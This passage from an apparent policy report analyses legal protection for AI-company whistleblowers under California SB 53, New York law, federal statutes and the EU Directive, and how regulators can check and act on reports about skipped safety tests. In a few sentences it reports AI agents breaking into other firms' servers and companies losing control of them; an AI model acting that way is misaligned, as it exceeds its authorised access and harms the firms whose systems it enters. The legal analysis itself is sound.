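Publicity has mixed effects. The October dismissals brought a congressional inquiry within a month, and OpenAI publicly repeated its commitment to outside evaluators. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) used the case to argue against self-regulation, noting that OpenAI had promised evaluators more access and then reportedly fired people for sharing information with them. But OpenAI stood by its decision, and each report about the case reminded OpenAI's remaining staff that safety researchers can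 lose their jobs overnight. That may discourage them even if OpenAI's account is true, because they cannot see the evidence and do not know what conduct led to the dismissals. Publicity also does little to protect employees from quieter retaliation, such as being moved to a dull project.

Ganz and Koch object that the public's safety should not depend on individuals who risk their livelihoods and rely on charities for advice. The remedies in section 1107.1 reduce that risk but do not remove it. An employee may win her case after two years and still find that other AI companies do not want to hire her. She also has to start the lawsuit herself, whereas the Attorney General can sue over a false safety statement even if no employee has lost a job.

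The critics are right that the $10,000 penalty is too low, and the Legislature could easily fix this by applying the $1 million maximum to retaliation. They are less convincing if they mean that a covered employee who reports to the Attorney General has little protection, because the burden of proof and the court orders both favour her. The more serious weakness, which a higher penalty would not fix, is that so many people cannot use those remedies, including contractors and employees who take a concern to METR instead of to a manager.

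## Reporting in New York and to US federal authorities

New York has no reporting channel built for AI, but its general whistleblower law covers more dangers and more people than California's SB 53, including contractors who have no protection in California. Federal agencies have no such channel either, and no federal law specifically protects AI employees, so an employee who wants to report to the federal government has to present her concern as one that falls under an agency's other responsibilities.

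### What the RAISE Act provides

New York's law on frontier developers, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, will apply from January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the Legislature, and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies much of California's SB 53, including the thresholds for computing power and revenue and the definition of catastrophic risk. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

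A new office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, will receive these reports. The Attorney General can sue a large frontier developer for breaking its safety framework, making false safety statements or hiding an incident. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

The office must also let members of the public report critical safety incidents. An employee faces the same limits here as with California's OES portal, since she cannot use the mechanism to report a skipped test and the office does not have to read her report. The Act does not guarantee her anonymity or a reply, but it exempts incident reports from the state's public records law.

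The final text of New York's RAISE Act contains no whistleblower protections of its own and only preserves rights that exist under other laws. An earlier version did protect whistleblowers, as the title of Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* indicates.

Employees can find out whether the law covers their employer more easily in New York than in California. A large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York, and the office must publish a list of the companies that have filed. An employee who finds her company on the list does not have to estimate how much computing power it used. A company that is not on the list may still be covered and breaking the filing rule, which can cost it $1,000 a day.

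### The Attorney General's portal

In September 2026 New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, urged workers at AI companies to report unsafe or illegal practices through her office's existing whistleblower portal. They can report anonymously, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026), an article on the local news site FingerLakes1.com. The alert named no company and was addressed to any worker with inside knowledge.

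James cannot enforce the RAISE Act until January, but she can already use the state's SHIELD Act, which requires reasonable data security, and her wider powers over privacy, hacking and fraud. She can therefore act now on an employee's report that their company left customers' data exposed, or that its agents broke into another firm's servers.

In November James announced a unit called ASSET, which will enforce the new duties on developers from January, according to *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026). If AI reports from the portal go to this unit, officials who work on AI will read them, whereas reports to California's general hotline may not reach such officials. The unit must also handle digital scams and privacy threats, so it may have little time for a complicated dispute about a model evaluation.

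### How section 740 protects a report

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law forbids retaliation in every industry. Its text, in the New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, defines employees to include former employees and independent contractors who have no employees of their own. A contractor who tests models for six months would normally qualify.

The law protects a person who reports an activity, policy or practice that she reasonably believes breaks a law or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". She does not have to work on safety, and no minimum number of people has to be at risk. The engineer who fears that an agent could shut down hospitals would have a good case even if her only job is to make agents faster, and even if criminals rather than the agent would start the attack. She would still need specific support for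 her fear, because a general belief that AI is dangerous would not be enough.

An employee can report to a manager or to a "public body". That term includes federal, state and local agencies, law enforcement, courts, legislatures and the US Congress. It excludes journalists and private groups such as METR, and probably the EU AI Office.

The main drawback is that an employee normally has to tell her employer first. She must make a good-faith effort to bring the problem to a manager's attention and give the company a reasonable opportunity to correct it before she goes to a public body. The law waives this step if:

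- there is an imminent and serious danger to public health or safety;
- she reasonably believes that telling the manager would lead to the destruction of evidence or other concealment;
- she reasonably believes that the manager already knows and will not fix the problem;
- the practice could endanger a child's welfare, or she reasonably believes that telling the manager would lead to physical harm.

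The evaluator could rely on the third exception, because a manager knew about the missing test and approved the release anyway. An employee who discovers a mistake no one else has noticed probably has no exception. If she reports anonymously to the Attorney General without telling her company, and the company later identifies her, she may have no protection. If she tells the company first, it will have reason to suspect her when the Attorney General contacts it. The safest course is to raise the matter with the company in writing, keep proof of the date somewhere the company cannot delete it, and set a short deadline if the danger is close.

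A person who suffers retaliation has two years to sue and can ask for a jury. The court can order reinstatement, lost pay, legal costs, a civil penalty of up to $10,000, and punitive damages if the employer acted wilfully or maliciously. The employer has a defence if it acted on other grounds, and section 740 does not require it to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, as California law does. A court can also make an employee pay the company's legal fees if the suit had no basis in law or fact.

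New York's law is better than California's for contractors and for people worried about a danger that breaks no law, but worse for an employee who wants to report directly to the state without her company knowing. An engineer who works only in San Francisco probably cannot use the New York law, even though James can receive her report.

### Which federal authority?

SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports to "a federal authority" but does not define the term. Agencies with investigative powers surely qualify, but the Institute for Law & AI notes that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic risks from AI. A report about a danger that breaks no law may therefore be protected without reaching anyone who can order the company to act. An employee has a better chance of prompting action if the reported conduct also breaks a rule that an agency already enforces.

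The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices what companies tell investors. Its fraud rules apply to both listed companies and private companies that sell shares. Suppose the evaluator's company told investors that every model passes a biological-weapons test before release. The missing test could make that statement fraudulent if the company knew it was false and investors would have considered it important. The SEC can subpoena records and seek fines and court orders, but it cannot make the company run the test.

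The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 separately protects people who report securities violations to the SEC in writing, with remedies that include reinstatement and double back pay. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018, in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers*, that this protection covers only people who have reported to the SEC. An employee who is fired after reporting only to her manager cannot gain this protection for that firing by writing to the SEC afterward.

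Employees of listed companies such as Google and Meta can also use the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects reports of shareholder fraud to a manager, a federal agency or a member of Congress. Anthropic's staff will have the same protection once its shares are listed. The company has filed for a listing and warned in the filing that AI may pose "existential risks to humanity", according to a headline in The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Such filings give employees more statements to check against what they see at work.

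The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against companies that deceive consumers. If the company published a false statement that the test had taken place, it might have deceived customers who relied on it. The FTC can demand documents and testimony, and often settles such cases with an order requiring years of outside audits. It usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, only for breaking an order or a specific rule. The FTC Act does not protect employees from retaliation, so the evaluator would have to rely on state law.

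If a company's agents have broken into someone else's computers, the FBI is the obvious place to report it, and Hugging Face itself contacted the FBI. But federal hacking law mostly punishes intentional access, and a company that lost control of its agents can argue that it did not intend the access. It is a federal crime to harm a person's livelihood in retaliation for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offence. Only prosecutors can enforce that rule, so employees cannot use it themselves to get their jobs back.

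### The 2024 complaint about OpenAI's secrecy agreements

In July 2024, two months after OpenAI's exit papers became public, whistleblowers complained to the SEC about the company's agreements with its staff. According to The Washington Post, which obtained their letter to the SEC's chairman, they alleged that the agreements made employees give up their right to whistleblower rewards and required them to get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. The whistleblowers asked the SEC to fine OpenAI for each improper agreement. OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make such disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit papers.

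The complaint was based on an SEC rule that forbids impeding anyone from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency, including by threatening to enforce a secrecy agreement. The rule does not require proof that the agreement silenced anyone. The SEC has applied the rule to private companies, so OpenAI's private status was no obstacle. In 2023 the agency fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 because its exit agreements made departing staff waive whistleblower rewards.

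The SEC appears not to have announced any penalty against OpenAI over the agreements. It normally keeps investigations secret and does not have to say when it drops one, so outsiders cannot tell whether it rejected the complaint or never finished looking into it. Even a successful complaint would have addressed only the secrecy terms, because the SEC has no power over the dangers employees wanted to discuss.

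### The federal bills

Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal law has no general whistleblower statute for private companies. Each law protects reports about a particular kind of wrongdoing, and warnings about AI safety usually fall outside all of them.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa introduced in May 2025, would protect AI employees who report a violation of federal law or a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. As introduced, the bill covers reports to managers, federal regulators, law enforcement and Congress. An employee who suffered retaliation would first file a complaint with the Department of Labor, and could sue in federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. Remedies would include reinstatement, back pay and damages, and employers could not force employees into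 private arbitration.

Two other proposals followed in 2026. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons of Delaware offered nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues praise the amendment for extending protection to contractors. They are less enthusiastic about the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft that also contains whistleblower provisions. All three measures were still proposals when they wrote in August. In October, ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) described Congress as inactive on AI regulation.

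Supporters argue that employees should not have to identify a violation of law before they warn the government that a model could kill people. They also note that the law protecting federal government employees has used the standard of danger for decades. Courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may report. The standard is easier for an engineer to apply than SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

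A developer could object that AI risks are largely forecasts, and that an employee who loses an argument about a forecast could then hand trade secrets to a government office with no expertise in the subject. The word "specific" partly answers this objection by excluding general pessimism. The worry about expertise is more serious, because Grassley's bill protects the person who reports but does not create an office to receive the report or give any agency power over a danger that breaks no law. California's experience suggests that legislators will be tempted to answer companies' objections by narrowing who qualifies, as they did when they removed contractors from SB 53. A better answer would be a secure channel staffed by people who can understand the reports.

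Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger protection, call the bills an important first step but see three significant gaps. They also describe a case that shows why the rules of proof matter. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male employee and that the decision was unrelated to her concerns. She denies the accusation. A federal right to complain would give someone in her position a forum, but she would still need evidence of why the company acted.

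### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Koch writes that one of its four commitments is to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. He also writes that President Trump called the accord "morally binding". Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by the end of the year.

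None of the commitments that Koch and Reuters describe gives employees a reporting route, and a voluntary accord could not give them a right to sue over retaliation. The accord may also put employees at new risk, because they will talk to private auditors more often, and neither section 1107.1 nor section 740 protects disclosures to a private auditor. Before telling an auditor about a skipped test, an employee should make sure that her job or a written policy allows it. She should also report the violation to a public authority.

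### Testimony to Congress and to the New York City Council

In October 2026, CBS News ran a video about an "Anthropic whistleblower" who had repeated his warning about AI in testimony. This was almost certainly Jacob Coxon, an engineer who left Anthropic in September and testified to the New York City Council, not Congress, on October 5. According to ABC News, he told the Council that humanity was "more likely than not" to lose control of AI on the current path, and that the companies' habit of fixing things later does not suit such a powerful technology. Representatives of Anthropic and other developers stressed their companies' attention to safety at the same hearing.

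*NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) reports that the Council's speaker, Julie Menin, invited current and former employees to come forward on the record or confidentially. Menin has also proposed giving whistleblowers who report violations by AI companies a share of the fines later recovered. WNYC's *The NYC Council is tackling AI* describes this as a pilot and the first scheme of its kind in the country. The Council was still considering the bill in October. Its value would depend on what fines the city can collect, since the state's Attorney General brings the lawsuits that lead to penalties under the RAISE Act.

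Section 740 protects testimony separately from reports. A witness does not have to tell her employer first if a public body is holding a hearing or inquiry into a practice of that employer that she reasonably believes is illegal or dangerous. The Council's hearing was about the risks posed by artificial intelligence in general, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts*, so a company could argue that it was not an inquiry into the company's own practices. A witness who describes a particular unsafe practice at her company is in a stronger position than one who makes general predictions about humanity's future, and she would be safer still if she had raised the practice with a manager beforehand.

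The same rules apply to reports to Congress if New York law governs her job. A call to a member's office counts as a report to a public body, so she normally has to tell her company first. She does not have to do so before testifying at a hearing about her company.

In California, section 1102.5 protects employees who testify before a public body conducting an investigation, hearing or inquiry, but only if they have reasonable cause to believe that their information reveals a violation of law. A congressional committee should count as such a body. A covered employee who testifies about a danger that breaks no law would have to persuade a court that Congress is "a federal authority" under section 1107.1. That phrase could include Congress, or it could mean only agencies that enforce the law. She can avoid most of that uncertainty by giving the Attorney General the same information before she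 testifies.

Outside those states, an employee's protection may depend on whether her evidence concerns fraud against shareholders or another subject that a federal statute covers. Congress can hold hearings and subpoena a company's records, but it cannot fine a developer for breaking its safety framework. Neither section 740 nor SB 53 requires a congressional office to keep an employee's name secret, so she should agree with the office in advance on who will learn it.

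## Checking a report without exposing its source

The official who receives the evaluator's report about the missing biological-weapons test has to find out whether it is true. Her company has most of the evidence, but any question he asks the company may help it identify her. He should therefore check as much as he can before contacting the company.

### From receipt to decision

The person checking a report first has to confirm that the regulator has authority over the matter. A lawyer can do most of this, but someone has to understand the computing figures. For example, an engineer may quote only the total for the first training run, while SB 53 also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A model reported as just below the threshold may therefore still be a frontier model.

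Next he judges urgency. The release is two days away, so he needs to know what the test measures, whether the previous model came close to the danger threshold, and whether the company could withdraw the new one. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall published weights. Neither the AI Office's deadlines nor California's hotline law requires anyone to read a report on the day it arrives. A supervisor could fix this at little expense by having one person read every new report the same day, only to judge its urgency.

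He then separates what the evaluator saw from what she concluded. She saw "not started" on a checklist and concluded that nobody had run the test. An official who knows how developers test models will think of other explanations. The company may have tested an earlier version of the model, and its framework may accept that result. An outside evaluator may have run the test under another name. An official without that knowledge does not know what to ask, so he can only believe or doubt her conclusion.

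The official's follow-up questions should cover what the whistleblower already knows, such as whether the framework accepts results from earlier versions and how many people know about the omission she reported. He should not ask her to look for more, because new searches may expose her and an American court may treat a search he requested as a government search.

He can also consult documents without alerting the company. The framework and the transparency report are public, and OES has the company's incident reports. Suppose the transparency report gives a result for the biological test. Either the evaluator is mistaken or the company has published a false statement, and the official can now ask about the published result, as any attentive reader could have done. An expert might also notice that the score is identical to the previous model's. If the company has redacted the passage, California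 law requires it to keep the full text for five years, so he knows there is a full version to request.

OES also has the summaries of risk from internal use, but these may be harder for the Attorney General to get. SB 53 requires OES to limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the provision that allows OES to pass on reports does not mention these summaries.

Finally, he opens an inquiry, refers the report to another authority or closes it. If he closes it and another employee describes a second skipped test six months later, the two reports together may justify an inquiry. He should ask how each person learned of the facts, because two employees repeating the same colleague's remark count as one source.

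### Who does this work

AIWI says that experts staff the AI Office's channel and mentions planned training, but it does not give the backgrounds of the three people who receive the reports. They are unlikely to know biology, cybersecurity and model evaluation equally well, so they will sometimes need help from colleagues. Pingen notes that the office has promised to restrict internal access to reports. The staff can keep that promise and still get help if they pass on only the technical question. A biologist does not need to read the report or know which company it concerns to explain whether a test on an earlier version of a model is good enough.

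California had to build its expertise after passing the law. A separate bill, SB 69, would have required the Attorney General to set up a dedicated AI team with legal and technical staff. Its author argued that state institutions "lack the capacity and expertise" to fully understand AI, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The bill stalled in committee in August 2025, according to CalMatters' *SB 69* (2025).

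The Attorney General's office went ahead without it. By late 2025 the office had announced that it was hiring an AI expert, according to Ganz and Koch. *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (Hu, Dastin and Cherney, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta told Reuters in February 2026 that he was building an AI accountability program. The office's complaint against OpenAI in November lists eight lawyers besides Bonta, so it can now put a sizeable team on an AI case. It is unclear whether hotline reports reach any of these people.

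OES has gained some expertise too. Michael Chen, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify* with Ziosi and colleagues, now works there. *Trust but Verify* counts the triage of information about AI incidents among the design choices that will shape for years how California manages risks. The Institute for Law & AI recommends that OES and the Attorney General work closely together. This would let the Attorney General's lawyers draw on OES's knowledge of incidents, but more people would see each report.

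Ganz and Koch cite an AIWI survey, taken before these channels existed, in which every respondent from a frontier lab had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. They do not give the number of respondents, and AIWI campaigns on whistleblowing, so the result is weak evidence about AI company employees in general.

### How a question identifies its source

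Suppose that 40 people at another company know that a test was skipped. Twelve of them can open the memo recording the decision, and three of those twelve attended the meeting where a manager made that decision. One of the three, an engineer, has reported the skipped test to a supervisor.

If the supervisor's letter asks the company only about the missing test, the source could be any of the 40 people who knew about it. If the letter also repeats a fact that appears only in the memo, the number of possible sources falls to 12. If it mentions a remark from the meeting, the number falls to three.

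Companies suspect some employees more than others, however. Suppose the engineer had already complained to her manager, so the company considers her ten times as likely to be the source as anyone else. If she is one of 40 possible sources, the company would put the chance that she is the source at 10 in 49, because the other 39 count as one each. If she is one of three, it would be 10 in 12.

| What the company learns from the letter | Possible sources | Suspicion of each person, if equal | Suspicion of the engineer who had complained |
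|---|---|---|---|
| Someone reported the missing test | 40 | 2.5% | 20% |
| The source knows what is in the memo | 12 | 8% | 48% |
| The source knows what someone said at the meeting | 3 | 33% | 83% |

Details can also identify a source in combination. If only one of the 12 people who can open the memo was among the three who attended the meeting, a letter that used details from both would identify that person.

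Paraphrasing the memo would hide its wording but not the fact that the source had read it. Mistakes can be even more revealing than quotations. If the engineer misremembers the meeting's date and the supervisor repeats the error, a manager may remember who made the same mistake in an email. A letter that arrives two days after the meeting also casts suspicion on the people who attended.

The suspicion would be just as strong if the engineer had complained internally and one of the other two had made the report. An official who narrows the possible sources to three people therefore endangers two who never contacted him. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects an employee whose employer wrongly believes they reported a violation, but Section 1107.1 has no such wording.

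### Asking without pointing at anyone

The supervisor could hide the source by requesting a whole class of records, such as the results of every test that the framework required over the past year, instead of asking about one test. If the company released nine models and had to run 30 tests on each, the supervisor would receive 270 sets of results. At 20 minutes per set, an official would take 90 hours, or more than two working weeks, to check them all for a gap that the engineer could have pointed out in a minute.

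A broad request also gives a reluctant company more to dispute. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations. No court has ruled on that claim, but a supervisor can expect a request for a year's records to take much longer than a request for a single record.

Asking several developers the same question protects the source better, because none of them can tell whether an employee has reported anything. But the question has to fit companies with different frameworks, so it becomes vaguer. "Did you complete all required tests before release?" is easier to evade than a question about section 4.2 of one company's framework. Asking several developers also makes companies that nobody has accused spend time and money on a reply.

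Writing to every company bound by a rule protects the source only if the rule binds several companies. In January 2026, OpenAI was the only publicly known large frontier developer, so a letter about compliance with SB 53 frameworks would have done little to protect the source. The AI Office, by contrast, can write to every company that signed the safety chapter of its Code of Practice.

A supervisor can also wait for a routine filing, because a question about a company's release documents or its quarterly summary for OES looks like ordinary supervision. In the evaluator's case, though, the release documents would appear only when the company released the untested model. If the company was using the model internally, the supervisor might wait three months for the quarterly summary while the model kept running, and the summary might not mention the problem.

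An existing investigation can also provide cover. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes an investigation into OpenAI and mentions broader monitoring of the AI industry's compliance. With that investigation under way, OpenAI would have little reason to attribute one more question about testing to a new whistleblower. Staff at a company that is not under investigation would get less cover.

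None of these methods is fast enough for a release in two days. The official could call the company and ask it to confirm that it has completed every test its framework requires. If he has never made such a call, the company will guess why he is calling now. A supervisor that asked every developer this question before each major release would avoid the problem, because the call would be routine whether or not anyone had made a report. Each call would take a few minutes, and the practice would probably protect whistleblowers better than any cover story invented after a report.

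Before contacting the company, the official should also send the proposed question to the whistleblower and ask whom it would lead the company to suspect. Unlike the official, she knows who attended which meeting. The AI Office's inbox makes this exchange possible even if she is anonymous.

### What the authority owes the whistleblower

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), the Whistleblower Directive, protects a whistleblower's identity and any other information from which someone could "directly or indirectly" deduce it. Staff handling the report may not disclose either to anyone else without her explicit consent. A letter that quotes a memo only one employee has read would therefore break the rule even if it left out her name. The Directive does not specify how small a group of possible sources must be before revealing it counts as identifying the whistleblower. A letter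 that narrows the possible sources to three people does not strictly identify anyone, but an official who knows that one of them has already complained internally should treat it as if it did.

National authorities can disclose a whistleblower's identity without her consent only where the law requires it in an investigation or court proceedings, and that requirement must be necessary and proportionate. They must tell her first and explain the reasons in writing, unless a warning would endanger the investigation or proceedings. Member states must penalise people who breach the duty of confidentiality.

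The Directive also regulates how authorities handle the report:

- They acknowledge it within seven days, unless the whistleblower asks them not to or the acknowledgement could expose her, for example because she wrote from a work address.
- They follow it up diligently, give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases, and tell her the final outcome of any investigation it triggers.
- If they lack the power to act, they pass it securely to an authority that has it, and tell her without delay.
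- If it reaches the wrong member of staff, that person must keep her identity secret and forward the report unchanged to the people responsible.

Member states may let authorities close a report that is clearly minor or that repeats an earlier one and adds nothing new, but the authority has to tell the whistleblower why. They may also let authorities deal with serious breaches first when many reports arrive, though the deadline for feedback stays the same.

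These duties bind national authorities but not the AI Office. The office relies on its own commitments and, according to the European Commission, on documented internal procedures for protecting whistleblowers' identities. If it leaked an identity, the Directive's penalties might not apply.

California promises much less. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, the hotline law requires confidentiality only during the "initial review" of a call, and nobody has to give the caller feedback. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests, and the public records law separately exempts complaints to the Attorney General, which should cover reports from everyone else. Neither exemption stops officials from sharing a report with each other.

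### Passing reports on in California

SB 53 does not require the Attorney General or OES to get a covered employee's consent or notify her when they pass her report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or another state agency. They must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security, but the list does not include the risk of exposing the employee.

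The omission is odd because the same law requires the Attorney General, when publishing an anonymised yearly summary of employees' reports, to exclude anything that would compromise a covered employee's confidentiality. The law has no such explicit requirement for sending a whistleblower's full report to a legislator. SB 53 doesn't stop officials from removing identifying details first, and a careful office would do so, but it doesn't require them to.

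The state's exemption from records requests may not apply after the report is shared, either. California's Legislature has its own open-records law, and federal agencies are subject to the federal Freedom of Information Act. Both laws have exemptions that could cover the report, but the employee would depend on the new recipient to use them. A legislator might also quote the report in a public hearing, or a federal agency that buys the developer's models might call the company to ask what is going on.

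The Attorney General still has good reasons to share some reports. He can do little about a danger that breaks no law, so a report of one may have no effect unless he passes it on. Federal scientists may also be the only officials who can judge whether a model's instructions for making a pathogen would work, partly because some of the relevant knowledge is classified.

In most cases the recipient needs the facts, not the report. A federal biologist can assess a model's output without knowing that it came from a meeting of three people, and a legislator who wants to improve the law needs to know what went wrong but not which team it happened in. The Attorney General's office should normally write a summary, show it to the employee if it can reach her, and then send it on the condition that the recipient asks before contacting the company. Sending the original makes sense when people could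 die before anyone has time to write a summary. The Legislature could make this the rule by adding the employee's confidentiality to the list of risks that officials must consider.

### False reports and fairness to the developer

Most wrong reports are probably honest mistakes. If an outside evaluator did run the biological test, the official can close the case. The employee keeps her protection if her belief was reasonable. Motives don't affect protection, so an engineer who reports a real violation because he hates his manager is protected as fully as one who acts out of concern for the public.

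The Directive requires member states to penalise deliberately false reports and provide for compensation for the damage they cause. SB 53 has no specific penalty for false reports, but someone who lies cannot meet its reasonable-cause test and so gets no protection under section 1107.1.

Penalties do little to deter an anonymous liar, who might be a competitor rather than an employee. An official can test whether the person works at the company by asking about details in documents the official already has, such as the names of internal systems in an earlier filing. The official should not rely on attached screenshots, which are easy to fake. A report is more useful if the person names the company system that holds the record, because the official can then compare the claim with the original.

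Under the Directive, the people and companies accused in a report, including developers, are entitled to be presumed innocent, to be heard and to see their file. National authorities must protect their identities during the investigation, and may use trade secrets from a report only as far as proper follow-up requires. These rules matter because news of an investigation can damage a company, or the career of a manager named in a report, long before anyone knows whether the accusation is true.

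Fairness seems to require contacting the company early so that it can explain itself, but protecting the source seems to require waiting. The regulator can reduce this conflict by making a neutral request for all the required test results, which does not reveal that anyone made a report. A company that ran the test in question can then clear itself quickly without having to answer an accusation.

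The company's right to see the file is harder to reconcile with secrecy, because the file may include the whistleblower's report. An authority can reduce the problem by proving the violation from the company's own records. For example, if the logs show that nobody ran a required test, the company can challenge the logs, and the authority may not need to rely on the employee's word.

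## Using inside evidence in an enforcement case

The evaluator's report probably won't prove in court that her company broke the law. A judge would want to see the release checklist itself and hear from someone who can explain it. But the Attorney General's office can learn from her report which records to demand, and those records may prove the violation without her.

### From report to charge

Suppose the company released the model on March 11 without running the biological-weapons test. On the same day it published a transparency report stating that it had completed every test its safety framework requires. The official handling the case has to compare what the company promised, what it told the public and what it did.

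To show what the company had promised, he needs the version of the framework that applied on March 9, when the manager approved the release. The company may answer that it had dropped the requirement on March 8. The old version on its website would not disprove this, because the company has 30 days to publish a change. So he should also ask for every draft and approval of a change since January 15, the date of the published version.

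For the public statement, he saves a dated copy of the transparency report and studies its exact wording. He can disprove "we completed every test our framework requires", but he would struggle to disprove "we evaluated the model extensively for biological risks" if the company had run any other biological tests.

Then he requests the records. With the evaluator's help, he can ask for the checklist and its history of changes, the computing logs from February 20 to March 9, the test results, and any contract with an outside evaluator. Otherwise he might ask for "all documents about safety testing" and spend months arguing about what that means. If the source needs protection, he can include the specific items in a broader request. The logs are better evidence than the checklist because an employee can run a test and forget to tick the box. If the logs contain no trace of the test and no outsider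 had access to the model, he has proved the omission without using her report.

The charge depends on what he finds:

| What the records show | Charge under SB 53 | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ran the test | Failure to follow the framework | The framework accepts a result from an earlier version |
| Nobody ran the test, but the company published that it had | Failure to follow the framework, and a false statement | The company made the statement in good faith |
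| Staff ran the test on March 10, after the approval | Failure to follow the framework | The delay did not affect safety |
| An outside evaluator ran an equivalent test before March 9 | Probably none | None needed |
| Nobody ran the test, and the company later hid a critical safety incident | Failure to follow the framework, and an unreported incident | The event did not meet the law's definition |

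A skipped test is never a critical safety incident in itself, so a charge of failing to report an incident needs other facts. A company can also avoid the false-statement charge by not mentioning the test, because SB 53 requires the transparency report to summarise the assessments the company conducted under its framework, not those it skipped.

### The good-faith defence

The California Legislature excused a developer's false statements if they were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. The exception does not cover failures to follow the framework, so a company that forgot to run a test has still broken the law, although the size of the penalty depends on how serious the violation was.

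In the evaluator's case, the person who wrote the transparency report may never have seen the checklist. The company would argue that she reasonably relied on the release manager. The state would reply that the manager knew about the missing test, and that a company should not escape liability by having an uninformed employee write its public statements. SB 53 does not specify whose knowledge counts. The manager's message telling the team to go ahead therefore matters much more to the false-statement charge than to the other charge, for which the logs are enough.

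The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex shows how the defence might work when the framework's wording is in doubt. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI used the model's safety report to clarify the rule. OpenAI reads the rule as requiring the extra safeguards for a model with high cybersecurity risk only if the model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI said that indirect tests and its internal experts had found no such autonomy, but that it had no definitive way to measure it. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the framework did not look ambiguous to him.

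Inside evidence could help either side. If minutes from months before the release contain OpenAI's narrower reading, the company probably believed it. If staff had always applied the broader reading, and managers adopted the narrower one only when the safeguards threatened to delay the launch, OpenAI's claim of good faith would be hard to accept. Outsiders cannot tell from the published documents which of these happened. The Attorney General's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating.

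### What each authority can demand

California's Attorney General can subpoena records and testimony before he files a lawsuit. If a company refuses or sends too little, he has to ask a court to enforce the subpoena. After he sues, he can use the ordinary tools of civil litigation, such as questioning witnesses under oath and asking the judge to penalise a party that withholds evidence.

The AI Office can require a provider of general-purpose models to hand over documents and information. If these are not enough to judge whether the provider complies, the office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider for refusing or for sending incomplete or misleading information. Before imposing a fine, it must tell the provider its preliminary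 findings and hear the reply.

Under the EU's AI Act, the same skipped test leads to a different charge. The Act does not penalise a company for breaking its own framework as such, so the AI Office would have to show that the company failed to assess a systemic risk. The broken promise would be good evidence of that, especially if the company had signed the Code of Practice. The office could also ask the company whether it ran the test. A false answer would itself be a violation, even if the company had never mentioned the test publicly.

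### What a violation can cost

The EU's maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. If the evaluator's company skipped one test and lied about it once, it would face at most $2 million, whatever its revenue. Ignoring exchange rates, the state would have to prove 600 violations to match the EU's figure for the €20 billion developer. The state might try to count each day or each user as a separate violation, but SB 53 does not define what counts as one violation, and a court may be reluctant to treat one omission as many.

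The $1 million penalty also applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer violates SB 53 if it publishes a false statement about catastrophic risk, but the law provides no penalty for that violation.

The Attorney General can fill some of these gaps with California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. The maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation, but courts can count a deceptive statement multiple times, such as once for each customer who received it. At 400 violations, the maximum total reaches $1 million. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic implants, under this law and a related one on advertising.

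The Unfair Competition Law also lets a judge order a company to change its practices, whereas SB 53 provides only for a financial penalty. An order to complete every required test before the next release might serve the evaluator's purposes better than a fine. The state can combine the two laws by basing an unfair competition claim on a breach of SB 53.

### When the danger breaks no rule

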